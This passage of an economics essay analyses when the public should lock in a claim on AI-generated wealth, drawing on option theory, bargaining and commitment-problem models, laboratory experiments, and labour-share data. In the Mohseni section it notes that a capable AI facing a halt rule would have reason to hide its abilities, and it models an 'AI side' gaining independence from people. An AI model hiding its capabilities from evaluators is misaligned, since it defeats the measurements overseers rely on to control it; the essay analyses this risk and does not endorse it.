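The rule can mean a long delay. In a version that Pindyck applies to pollution, a policy passes the ordinary test once each ton does $16 of harm a year. The harm is currently $20, but under the rule, the government should wait until it reaches $32.

Pindyck's government can adopt the policy whenever it likes. To find β for an opportunity that may vanish, let *F* be the value of the right to sign, which depends on *V*. Suppose *V* grows at an average rate α and has volatility σ, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change. Let *r* be the discount rate. As long as waiting is the best choice, the value of the right must grow by *rF* a year on average, because *F* already includes all future gains discounted at *r*. Movements in *V* add α*VF*′ + ½σ²*V*²*F*″ a year, where *F*′ is the slope of *F* and *F*″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The chance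 of losing the right subtracts λ*F*. So

α*VF*′ + ½σ²*V*²*F*″ − λ*F* = *rF*

Moving λ*F* to the other side turns *rF* into (*r* + λ)*F*, so a right that may vanish at rate λ is worth the same as a permanent one discounted at *r* + λ. *Optimal Stopping and Utility in a Simple Model of Unemployment Insurance* (2019) uses the same step for a person who chooses when to enter an insurance scheme but may lose the chance at a random time.

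The equation has a solution of the form *F* = *AV*^β, where *A* is a constant, provided that ½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = *r* + λ. The positive root is

β = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2(*r* + λ)/σ²]

Two conditions determine the threshold, *V*\*. At the threshold, the right must be worth what people get by signing, so *F* = *V*\* − *C*. The slopes of these two values must also match, so *F*′ = 1; otherwise people could do better by moving the threshold slightly. Because *F* = *AV*^β, its slope is β*F*/*V*, so a slope of 1 at the threshold means that *F* = *V*\*/β. Substituting this into the first condition gives *V*\*/β = *V*\* − *C*, and hence *V*\* = *C* × β/(β − 1).

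The hazard rate λ does not belong in α, the claim's growth rate. Economists often write α as *r* − δ, where δ is the yearly return that people miss by not yet owning the claim. Replacing *r* with *r* + λ there too would mean assuming that the claim grows faster because the chance to obtain it may disappear. The derivation also assumes that a signed claim is safe. If the same loss of leverage could destroy signed claims, *V* would be lower and there would be less reason to hurry.

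With *r* and δ both at 4%, so that α is zero, the multiples are as follows.

| Hazard rate λ | Multiple of cost at 20% volatility | Multiple of cost at 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.73 |
| 10% a year | 1.46 | 2.09 |
| 30% a year | 1.27 | 1.62 |

Suppose a government could get a stake worth 1.5 times what it would give up. At 20% volatility, roughly that of a broad stock market, it should hold out for more if its leverage is secure and accept if the hazard rate is 10%. At 40%, not unusual for a single technology company, it should hold out even if the hazard rate is 30%. A more volatile claim is more likely to become very valuable, and anyone who hasn't yet signed can walk away if it becomes worthless. So disagreement about what AI companies are worth doesn't automatically favour a quick deal, even when leverage is fading.

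At 20% volatility, the first ten percentage points of hazard cut the premium over cost from 100% to 46%, while the next twenty cut it only to 27%. Knowing whether the hazard rate is close to zero or close to 10% therefore matters more than knowing whether it is 10% or 30%. Pindyck similarly argues that climate economists spend too much effort on the discount rate, which plausibly lies between 2% and 5%, when the plausible range for volatility is much wider. For entitlements, the plausible range for the hazard rate λ is also wide.

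The multiple never drops below 1, however high the hazard rate gets. The risk of losing leverage can therefore justify accepting a modest deal, but not one that costs more than it is worth. This is a reason to doubt negotiators who say that any agreement is better than none, though they could still be right if *V* leaves out something the claim would protect, such as people's ability to defend their other rights later.

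People who follow the rule will often end up with nothing. With 20% volatility, a 10% hazard rate and an initial offer worth exactly what it costs, someone who waits until the offer is worth 1.46 times its cost will lose the opportunity about 65% of the time. The rule is still best on average, because signing at once would gain nothing and the other 35% of cases pay well. An investor with many projects can tolerate those odds, but a country that negotiates one settlement with its AI companies might reasonably accept a lower average gain to reduce the risk of getting nothing.

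The model also assumes that people can sign at any moment, but political opportunities come at irregular intervals. *Optimal Stopping with Randomly Arriving Stopping Opportunities* (2023) distinguishes two resulting risks. *Opportunity risk* is the possibility that no further chance comes, which lowers the value of waiting and usually calls for more caution. *Timing risk* comes from not knowing how long the next chance will take to arrive, and it can help or hurt. People might keep their leverage for years but have only a few occasions to use it, so the λ in the formula should probably be higher than the rate at which leverage itself disappears.

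A single threshold is the right kind of rule only under certain conditions, which *Variational View to Optimal Stopping Problems for Diffusion Processes and Threshold Strategies* (2015) gives. These conditions hold for the steady random movement assumed here, but a claim whose value could collapse overnight, perhaps because a court strikes it down, would need a separate analysis.

### How well people time such decisions

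Few people could calculate β, but they might still learn to act as if they had. Oprea, Friedman and Anderson tested this in a laboratory in *Learning to wait* (2009). Their 2007 working paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, describes the experiment in detail. The subjects, 69 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, each played six practice rounds and then 80 rounds for money.

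At the start of a round, a student saw the cost of an investment and a line on a screen showing its value, which started equal to the cost and then moved about five times a second. Clicking a button earned the student the value minus the cost at that moment. The round could end at any time, and a student who hadn't clicked by then earned nothing. The researchers wrote the odds on a whiteboard. Each student played under one of four sets of odds, which combined small or large movements in value (1.55% or 3% a step) with a short or long expected length for the round (about 29 or 67 seconds). The chance of an upward step also differed slightly.

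Oprea and colleagues measured the premium, which is how far the value had risen above the cost when a student invested. A value of 1.5 times the cost is a premium of 50%. In 56% of the rounds, the round ended before the student invested. This was more likely when the student was waiting for a high premium, so a simple average of the observed premiums would have been too low. The researchers corrected for this with a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early.

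| Size of steps and expected life | Best premium | Average premium in the first 20 rounds | Average premium in the last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps, short life | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| Small steps, long life | 49% | 26% | 37% |
| Large steps, short life | 50% | 31% | 40% |
| Large steps, long life | 80% | 48% | 80% |

Students did well from the start when waiting was worth little. In the other three groups they invested too early but improved with practice. The perfect average in the last row is misleading, because many students in that group were far from the best premium and their errors roughly cancelled out. The standard deviation of their premiums rose from 21 percentage points in the first 20 rounds to 82 in the last 20.

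Students also reacted too weakly to the risk of losing the opportunity. The higher expiry risk should have reduced the average premium by 31 percentage points, but the premium fell by only 20. Students adjusted mainly in response to their own mistakes, asking for a higher premium after investing too early and a lower one after missing a profitable chance.

Nobody will get 80 attempts at an AI entitlement, so the early rounds are the better guide. They suggest that inexperienced people accept too little when they could profitably hold out, even when they know the exact odds. But the students were deciding alone and could act with one click. A legislature can't sign anything without a majority, which pushes it towards delay whatever its members think. The students' weak reaction to expiry risk seems more likely to carry over to real negotiations. A negotiator who reacted the same way would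 change course too little on learning that the opportunity was likely to expire sooner than expected.

### When it pays to learn first

So far we have assumed a constant hazard rate, but it may be low now and rise as AI systems take over more work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) studies a rising hazard in a different setting, where a company can pause AI development to do safety research. The research makes all later AI systems safer, but the existing system could cause a catastrophe during the pause.

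An extra month of research is worthwhile when

*m* × *A* > *w*

Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of running the current system for a month. Knowledge is measured so that a small amount *m* reduces every later hazard by about the fraction *m*. The left side is therefore the hazard that a month of learning removes, and the right side is the hazard people face during that month.

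Gan's numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. At the start, a one-month pause with research continuing at the usual pace removes about 0.119 of that hazard and adds only 0.002, so pausing is clearly worthwhile. The benefit then shrinks, and from month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good, because the current system is by then dangerous to run and new knowledge can reduce little of the remaining danger.

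It is sometimes better to delay a pause than to start it immediately. If safety research becomes three times as productive as AI advances, and half of what researchers learn at the beginning no longer applies at the end, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. If only one of the two assumptions holds, the best time to start is within about the first two months, and waiting until then gains almost nothing.

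A regulator who also wants to keep the hazard below a ceiling at all times can easily start the pause too early or too late. With both assumptions and a ceiling of 0.15 a month, the pause has to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then the knowledge is too weak to protect the final systems, and afterwards the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling. These dates, unlike the inequality itself, depend on one group's judgements about a scenario that may never happen, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety.

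The same trade-off applies to entitlements. Learning is most worthwhile while the hazard is still low and the most important choices lie ahead. But the pause in Gan's model also keeps the hazard from rising, and a legislature can't do that just by postponing its decision.

Suppose people in the running example need five years to learn which world they are in, and the hazard rate is 2% in the first year but doubles every year after that. The rates add up to 62%, just above the break-even total of 58.8%, so waiting is worth about 58 and fixing a claim now is slightly better. More than three-quarters of the risk falls in the last two years, so people who judged by the early years would conclude that they could safely wait. If a pause kept the hazard rate at 2% throughout, waiting would be worth about 91. People who want more time to choose the right claim therefore have a strong reason to ask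 for slower AI development, but a much weaker reason to postpone an agreement while development continues at full speed.

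## Bargaining with a party whose power is growing

The calculations so far treat the loss of leverage as a risk that people face alone. But an entitlement is an agreement with the owners of the AI systems, who can also wait. If the owners expect to need workers and permits less each year, they will have less reason each year to keep their promises. People who foresee this may refuse a deal that would have made both sides richer.

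### Promises that a rising party can't make

Political scientists came across this problem when they asked why wars happen. War destroys wealth, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they may not. They may bluff about their strength, so that neither knows what the other would accept. Even governments that know everything about each other may face a *commitment problem*. A party whose power is rising cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will be able to demand better ones once it is stronger.

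Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed how large a shift in power must be to rule out a deal. A two-period example illustrates his reasoning. Suppose an economy produces 100 in each period if the transition to AI goes ahead. In period one, people can still halt the transition permanently, which would reduce output to 80 per period, with 60 going to them and 20 to the owners. By period two, people can no longer halt it, and the owners can keep 90 of the 100 regardless of what they promised earlier.

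| What happens | People get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|
| People halt the transition | 60 + 60 = 120 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Both sides keep a 65–35 deal | 65 + 65 = 130 | 35 + 35 = 70 |
| Owners keep that deal only in period one | 65 + 10 = 75 | 35 + 90 = 125 |
| Owners pay out everything in period one | 100 + 10 = 110 | 0 + 90 = 90 |

Both sides prefer the 65–35 deal to a halt. But people know that the owners will pay 10 in period two, not 65, so they expect a total of 75 from the deal and choose to halt, which gives them 120. The owners can't fix this by paying more at the start, because even all of the first period's output would bring people's total to only 110. The two sides together lose 40, even though neither is mistaken or malicious.

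The owners would gladly bind themselves if they could. Suppose they give up enough power that they can keep only 75 in period two. By paying people 95 now and 25 later, they can then match what people would get from a halt and still have 80 for themselves, twice what a halt would leave them. Fearon makes the same point about states, which may gain by limiting their own strength. In 19th-century Europe, governments that won territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. Owners of AI systems could do something similar by handing over voting shares early, if they could not take them back.

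Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side can secure grows by more than the bargaining surplus from one period to the next. The surplus is what remains after each side gets what it could secure by acting alone. The speed of the shift in power therefore matters as well as its size. A modest concession from the rising side today can make up for the other side's loss next year if power shifts gradually, but even everything available today may not be enough if it shifts all at once.

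In Fearon's account, the declining side may attack because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear being attacked. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's policy in the Balkans once it grew stronger. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wouldn't have been worth proposing. Fearon doubts that this problem alone caused the war. Applied to entitlements, his argument implies that people could have good reason to halt AI development even if they were sure that its owners meant them no harm.

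### A laboratory test

A long shared future usually helps people cooperate, since each can punish the other for cheating. When power is shifting, it can make cooperation harder, because the declining side faces more years in a weaker position. Tingley tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) with 72 people recruited through a university laboratory.

The participants played in anonymous pairs. Player A proposed how to divide a pie, and player B accepted or refused. After a refusal, each lost 0.2 of a pie, and a lottery gave one of them the whole pie in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% in later rounds. After each round, the game had a 30% chance of continuing for half the participants and a 70% chance for the other half. Everyone knew all the odds.

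In Fearon's model, B should refuse every first-round offer when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, *c* is B's cost of fighting, and δ is the chance that the game continues. When δ is 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so B should refuse. The lottery is worth 2.13 pies to B on average, while accepting is worth only 1.56 even if A gives B the entire first pie. When δ is 0.3, the left side is negative, and B should accept any first offer of at least 0.73.

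After the participants had some experience, those in B's position refused 63% of first-round offers in the long game and 51% in the short one. That difference is only weak evidence, since chance alone would produce one at least as large in the predicted direction about 8% of the time. In both games, almost everyone refused offers of less than half the pie. Without those offers, the rates were 61% and 45%, and chance is a less likely explanation for the difference. The effect was in the predicted direction but much smaller than the theory predicts, since in theory B always refuses in the long game.

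The difference was also larger in the second half of the experiment than in the first, probably because participants had learned. The students in Oprea and colleagues' waiting experiment also needed practice. A public negotiating its first and only AI entitlement would have no such practice, and may well accept a generous opening payment without asking what will follow it.

### Temporary power and lasting institutions

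Groups that expect to lose their power can fight, but they can also demand a change in who makes later decisions. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) use this idea in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* to explain why 19th-century elites gave votes to people who would then tax them.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that can mount a revolution in some years but not in others. When the majority can revolt, the elite can either hand over money or extend the vote. When it can't, the elite pays nothing. If the threat arises in only one year out of twenty, the poor know that a promise of redistribution will bring them money about that rarely. They will revolt unless they get the vote, which lets them set taxes even in years when they can't revolt. If the threat arises in most years, the promise is credible, and the elite can keep its power by paying. So a group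 that rarely has leverage has more reason to insist on a permanent change than one that often has it.

Acemoglu and Robinson find this pattern in Britain, where the Reform Act of 1832 followed two decades of riots. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Parliament extended the vote much further in 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. Germany had the most developed socialist party of the time, and its rulers created a welfare state while keeping real power to themselves, which fits the case of a frequent threat. Historians have also attributed the extension of the vote to changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three contributed but consider the threat of revolution the main cause, though a handful of countries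 is too few to settle the matter.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) later made the general point that political institutions determine who benefits from policy today and also regulate who will hold power in future. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining the economics Nobel prize the two shared with Simon Johnson, traces the persistence of harmful institutions to the same commitment problem.

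People's leverage over AI companies looks rare and temporary. Their consent to construction, for example, counts for less once the data centres are running. By this reasoning, voting shares in the companies are a better use of that leverage than a yearly payment that Congress must approve each time. In Sanders's bill, the commission that votes the public's shares may matter more than the $1,000 a year.

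The argument assumes, as Acemoglu and Robinson openly state, that an elite can't take votes back once it has granted them. But their own historical account includes a counterexample. France introduced universal male suffrage after the 1848 revolution, and in 1850 its government took the vote away from 2.8 million men.

### How much leverage is enough

Elites in the 19th century still needed workers, whether or not workers could vote. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models what happens if that need disappears. The two parties are people and "the AI", which Mohseni treats as acting as if it had goals. If AI systems remain tools, the second party is whoever controls them, and this reading is more useful for a negotiation over entitlements. Here, "AI side" refers to both.

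The two parties divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x* and the AI side gets the rest. Two quantities determine how much the AI side would concede if it cared nothing for people:

- θ is the AI side's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. It is 0 if the AI side depends on people completely and 1 if it doesn't need them at all.
- γ is the cost that people can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what the AI side could produce with all the resources and full human help.

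With no agreement, the AI side produces θ − γ of that maximum. With an agreement it produces 1 − *x*, as long as people's share is enough to sustain the labour and institutions that it relies on. It therefore prefers an agreement only if 1 − *x* is more than θ − γ, which means that

*x* < 1 − θ + γ

Let *x*ₕ be the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI. They can get more than that from an indifferent AI side only if *x*ₕ < 1 − θ + γ, where 1 − θ is their leverage from what they supply and γ is their leverage from what they can threaten.

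Suppose people need a share of 0.20 and γ is 0.05. The AI side would concede up to 0.55 when it is half independent (θ = 0.50) and up to 0.25 when θ is 0.80. Once θ reaches 0.85, the limit falls to 0.20 and leverage fails. Without the threat, leverage would fail at a θ of 0.80.

Economic growth reduces the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI. In the version Mohseni uses for calculations, that share, *x*ₕ, is 1/*s*, where *s* is how many times more productive AI has made the resources in human hands. A share of 0.20 is enough if that productivity has risen fivefold. If it rises tenfold, people need only 0.10, and their leverage lasts until θ reaches 0.95. But being as well off as before AI is a low standard in an economy many times larger, and Mohseni does not claim that it is fair. People who want a larger share will sooner lose the leverage to insist on it.

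The AI's capability doesn't appear in the inequality, because greater capability multiplies the AI side's output by the same factor with or without people. It matters indirectly, through γ. A strike or blockade that reduces output by 50 units removes 5% of an output of 1,000 but only 0.5% of an output of 10,000, so as output grows, people must be able to do more damage to keep the same leverage.

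Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee a good result. It shows that a tolerable agreement exists, but whether people get it depends on bargaining power. When the AI side has nearly all of that power, people get either their *disagreement payoff* (what they would have if bargaining failed) or the minimum that keeps them useful, whichever is higher. In Mohseni's illustration of a gradual transition, people need a third of the resources, so a tolerable agreement exists until θ reaches about 0.67. They fall below their old standard of living at about 0.34, so a public that monitored only whether AI still needed workers would notice the decline too late.

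Once θ is 1 and people can threaten nothing, their share depends only on the AI side's goodwill. Mohseni measures goodwill as the weight α that the AI side puts on people's welfare, with the rest on its own goals. If people need a 20% share, α must be at least 76% when the AI side's capability is 10 and at least 97% when it is 100. These percentages depend on the units in which the model measures each side's payoff. The rise towards 100% also assumes that the AI side always has a use for more resources, which may be false. Goodwill may also be hard to sustain. If AI variants that keep more resources spread faster, a variant that leaves people 20% will spread more slowly than one that leaves them nothing, unless penalties take at least 20% of the second variant's resources on average. If monitors caught half the offenders, they would have to confiscate at least 40% of what each one held.

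People are also several parties rather than one. In Mohseni's model, if the AI side can buy what it needs from several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI side needs the input. In one calculation, a twentieth of the population controls that input and stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even with no goodwill from the AI side. Everyone else needs α to be 81% when θ is only 0.5, partly because Mohseni assumes that they have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Chipmakers and power station owners could therefore have plenty of leverage while the general public has almost none.

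### Halting the transition

Mohseni also analyses when people would halt the transition. After people and the AI side reach an agreement in period one, people can stop the transition and keep the agreed terms. If they let it continue, they must negotiate again with a more capable and more independent AI side. They halt whenever they expect the later agreement to give them less than the current one.

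A halt is wasteful if some later division would have left both sides at least as well off and one of them better off. If the AI side can commit in period one to a share in period two, wasteful halts disappear, because it will offer enough to avoid being stopped. Mohseni calculated an example in which capability rises from 2 to 100, using 1,681 combinations of later independence and bargaining power. With no goodwill and no commitment, people halt wastefully in 65% of them. A moderate α of 80% raises this to 86%, because it makes the first agreement so generous that people have more to protect. Wasteful halts disappear only when α is nearly 100%. The 65% and 86% are shares of the combinations tested, so they don't measure how likely a wasteful halt is.

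A *commitment device* is an arrangement that penalizes a party for going back on its word or prevents it from doing so. Its terms have to be negotiated, so the time to build one is while people can still halt the transition. An AI side that fears a halt will accept limits on its own later conduct to avoid one. Once people can no longer halt the transition, it would get nothing in return for accepting those limits. The device must also be enforceable against a party that may later be clever enough to defeat it.

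Keeping the ability to halt AI would be another way out. Fearon notes that if the declining side could commit to fighting later, its bargaining position would not decline and it would have no reason to fight now. For people, that means keeping some way to impose losses on AI after it no longer needs their labour, and knowing when to use it. Mohseni shows that if people will halt any AI they know is highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it cares about people. A rule to halt AI at some measured level of capability could therefore make that measurement unreliable.

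### Deals that depend on ignorance

So far the reason for acting early has been that one side is getting weaker. The deals that Forethought defends depend instead on shared ignorance, as insurance does, and they come in three kinds:

- *Relative shares.* Two parties who don't know which of them will come out ahead agree to divide the gains.
- *Material stakes.* The parties don't know how large the gains will be, and the one who minds risk less insures the other.
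- *Normative stakes.* The parties don't know which moral view further reflection will support, and each gives up resources in the case that matters less to them.

In Forethought's example of material stakes, Annie and Bob will each have 100 if the economy booms and 10 if it doesn't, with equal chances. Annie cares only about the average, but Bob minds risk, so the gamble is worth only about 31.6 to him. If Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 in a boom and Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 otherwise, Bob's gamble becomes worth about 35.5 to him and Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. An entitlement could work the same way, with households giving up part of the gains from a boom in return for a minimum income.

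The normative kind can produce larger gains. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that resources will turn out to do a hundred times as much good as usual, while Ben values them equally in every case. Each has 50 units. If Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the unlikely case occurs, in exchange for 6 of hers if it doesn't, Ava's expected impact nearly doubles and Ben gains slightly. But they need a judge they both trust to decide which moral view has won, and no such judge exists yet.

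### The surplus from dividing the gains

Forethought's main model is about relative shares. Two great powers, such as the United States and China, expect one of them to gain a decisive advantage from AI. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both agree that the first power will win with probability *p*.

Each power values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and that of 1 is 0, so competing is worth 4*p* to the first power. A guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units would be worth exactly the same. For the second power the figure is 10^(4(1 − *p*)). Whatever is left after giving each side its guaranteed equivalent is the surplus:

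*S*(*p*) = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

At even odds each side would accept as little as 100 units instead of competing, so the surplus is 9,800.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader must get at least | Other side must get at least | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some deal is always possible as long as the leader isn't certain to win, but the terms become more lopsided as its chance of winning rises. The leader would accept an even split only while that chance is below about 92%.

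The surplus should also be expected to shrink with time, and the proof has two steps. If both powers are rational and have the same information, today's *p* must equal their average forecast of tomorrow's. If they expected it to rise, they would have raised it already. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The second step is about the shape of *S*. Its second derivative is

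*S*″(*p*) = −16(ln 10)² × (10^(4*p*) + 10^(4(1 − *p*)))

which is always negative, so the graph of *S* bends downwards everywhere. For such a curve, Jensen's inequality says that the average height at two points is lower than the height at their average. News that moves *p* up or down therefore lowers the surplus on average, whatever the starting odds.

The result holds even when the odds might become more equal. Suppose the leader's chance is 90% today and is equally likely to be 81% or 99% next year. The surplus will then be 8,256 at 81% or 879 at 99%. The average is about 4,568, well below today's 6,016.

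### Who gains from delay

A shrinking surplus doesn't mean that delay hurts both sides equally. If the two powers in that example always split the surplus evenly, they end up with these shares:

| | Deal now | Deal later at 81% | Deal later at 99% | Average if they wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 6,989 | 5,866 | 9,560 | 7,713 |
| Other side | 3,011 | 4,134 | 440 | 2,287 |

On average, delay helps the leader and hurts the weaker side. Forethought reaches the same conclusion, contrary to the intuition that the weaker side should delay in case its luck changes.

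Forethought argues that the weaker side can persuade the leader to sign early by accepting a smaller share. This reflects an idea economists associate with Ronald Coase, that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements should not leave a mutual gain unclaimed. Waiting is worth as much to the leader as a guaranteed 7,488 units, and as much to the weaker side as a guaranteed 1,349. That leaves about 1,162 of the 10,000 units to bargain over. Both sides are better off signing today if the deal guarantees each of them more than waiting is worth to it.

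That gain comes entirely from avoiding risk. Every column in the table adds up to 10,000, so waiting destroys no resources as long as the powers make a deal later. Waiting changes who gets the resources and makes the shares uncertain. Two powers that cared only about their average share would gain nothing from a deal at any date.

Side payments can remove the leader's reason to stall, but they don't solve the commitment problem. In the example, the leader must hand over about 2,400 units after it has won, when it could keep them all. The weaker side can offer to take a smaller claim, but that doesn't make the leader's promise easier to believe. Acemoglu (2003), in *Why not a political Coase theorem?*, argues that inefficient policies and institutions are common because they serve whoever holds political power at everyone else's expense. A government that depends on AI companies for revenue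 might leave a good deal unsigned for the same reason.

### Two separate reasons to hurry

A party has reason to make a deal early if its leverage will fall or if uncertainty about the outcome will be resolved, and either can happen without the other. In the two-period example, everyone knows that the owners will become stronger, so there is no uncertainty to insure against. People should still seek terms in period one, because they can halt the transition only then. Two companies of equal and stable strength, on the other hand, might not know which of them will make the breakthrough. Neither is losing leverage, but they can insure each other only until they find out.

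The remedies differ too. Slowing AI development preserves leverage, but it doesn't help an insurance deal if research during the pause reveals the winner. A device that lets people halt AI later would make falling leverage less of a reason to hurry, but it wouldn't bring back a deal that depended on not knowing who would win.

The distinction also complicates the case for learning before choosing a claim. In the running example, people who wait and keep their leverage can still obtain whichever claim turns out to be right, but the owners learn during the wait too. AI companies' shareholders will resist giving up stock if it becomes clear that the companies will keep their profits, and may offer it readily if competition is clearly going to eliminate those profits, since the stock will then be worth little. Before anyone knows who will end up with the gains, AI companies and landowners could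 agree that whichever group does will pay the public, so that each promises money it may never owe.

Forethought compares such agreements to choices behind a *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. This gives them a reason to choose rules that work well from every position. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they would maximise average welfare, and the philosopher John Rawls argued that they would protect whoever ends up worst off. Once people know their positions, they bargain according to what they can threaten. Forethought admits that the veil before an AI boom is only partial, and it proposes safeguards for people who might sign away too much.

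### From rival states to a public and its AI companies

Fearon's model probably fits governments racing to build advanced AI better than a public seeking an entitlement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the model to that race and argues that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A state that wins a war may secure what it wants for decades, but what voters and workers gain through strikes and laws may not last, because strikes end and later legislatures can repeal laws.

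For entitlements, a peaceful and efficient agreement on poor terms may be a greater danger than conflict. Suppose that people in the two-period example could halt the transition only for period one. A halt would then give them 60 now and 10 later, or 70 in all. The owners could match that by offering 60 in period one, and people would have no reason to refuse, even though they knew that they would get 10 afterwards. They would end up with 70 of a total of 200, without any conflict or waste. Powell's condition would not detect this outcome, because it identifies only the cases in which bargaining breaks down.

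Courts give people an advantage that rival states lack. No higher authority can enforce a treaty between rival states, but a government can hold a company to a contract for as long as it is willing to. However, governments have trouble binding themselves. Powell treats one Congress's inability to bind the next as the same type of commitment problem as anarchy between states.

Forethought's surplus applies only partly to bargaining over AI wealth. The two powers in its main example start at even odds, but the owners of AI companies already know that they are owners. If their chance of ending up with nearly everything is 99%, the surplus is only 879, even when both sides are equally averse to risk. Investors who spread their money across many companies may barely mind risk. If the owners care only about their average share while the public still values resources by their logarithm, the surplus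 falls to about 4,900 at even odds, 997 at 90% and 99 at 99%. It still shrinks with time, because the public's part of the formula curves the same way.

Some other parties are less sure who will gain from AI. Rival AI companies don't know which of them will dominate, and most countries don't know whether the profits will end up within their borders. Forethought's kind of deal looks most promising between these parties, and the public could benefit if each company promised it a share of any very large profits. Between the public and the owners as a group, the case for acting early depends mainly on leverage, so it is only as strong as the evidence that the public's leverage is falling and that people can still use what they have.

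## Estimating how fast leverage falls and knowledge arrives

Whether to sign now or wait depends on how fast people lose leverage and how fast they learn which claim to ask for. Nobody measures either rate directly, but some published figures track parts of people's leverage. Forecasts of AI progress are relevant to both rates, although they were made to answer other questions.

### Four indicators of leverage

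Labour's share of income has the longest record. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that workers received 52.7% of US business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Commerce Department figures put pay and benefits at 49.6% of all domestic income in the same quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which that share is below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

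AI can explain only the latest part of this decline. The first measure stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), which reports a speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank. A fall from that range to 52.7% over about 25 years is less than 1% a year. In the running example, bargaining terms would have to worsen by nearly 10% a year to justify fixing a claim now. Workers' real hourly pay is also still rising. It grew by 0.7% over the past four quarters, though output per hour grew by 2.4%.

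Labour's share of income is a poor guide to how much a strike would hurt, though. An oil rig's crew earns a small part of the oil's sale price, but production stops without them. People keep a lot of leverage as long as production needs at least one task that only they can do, and they could lose most of it quickly once no such task remains.

Employment in the jobs most exposed to AI should react sooner, because employers can stop hiring long before national income figures change. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI language models could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs.

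Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace, at 89% of its 2022 level instead of 110%. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines are largest where people use AI to automate tasks.

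Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Even if AI did cause it, employers have only stopped needing beginners, who never had much leverage. They still depend on experienced staff, whose employment shows no comparable gap. But an employer who trains few beginners today will have few experienced people in ten years, and may expect not to need them.

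AI companies also need people to make chips, run power stations and build data centres. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) note in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that manual work may take longer to automate than mental work. Some manual work, such as wiring a substation, is much harder than folding laundry, which the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to do at roughly human speed by 2027 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

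The faster companies want to grow, the more leverage people have from being able to withhold consent to construction. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power devoted to frontier AI doubles every six months. A company planning to expand at that pace would quadruple its capacity in a year, so a one-year block on new sites would leave it with 75% less capacity than planned. If capacity doubled only every four years, the same block would leave it with about 16% less. These figures overstate the effect somewhat, since some of the growth comes from putting better chips in existing buildings. Still, this leverage should stay high for as long as companies are racing to expand, however many data centres they already have.

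Of the indicators, this dependence on physical work has the least data. A useful statistic would be the hours of human work that go into each new megawatt of data centre capacity. It would show when robots were taking over this work, but it would be a poor guide to how the general public was faring, since in Mohseni's model a small group that controls a vital input can prosper while everyone else loses out.

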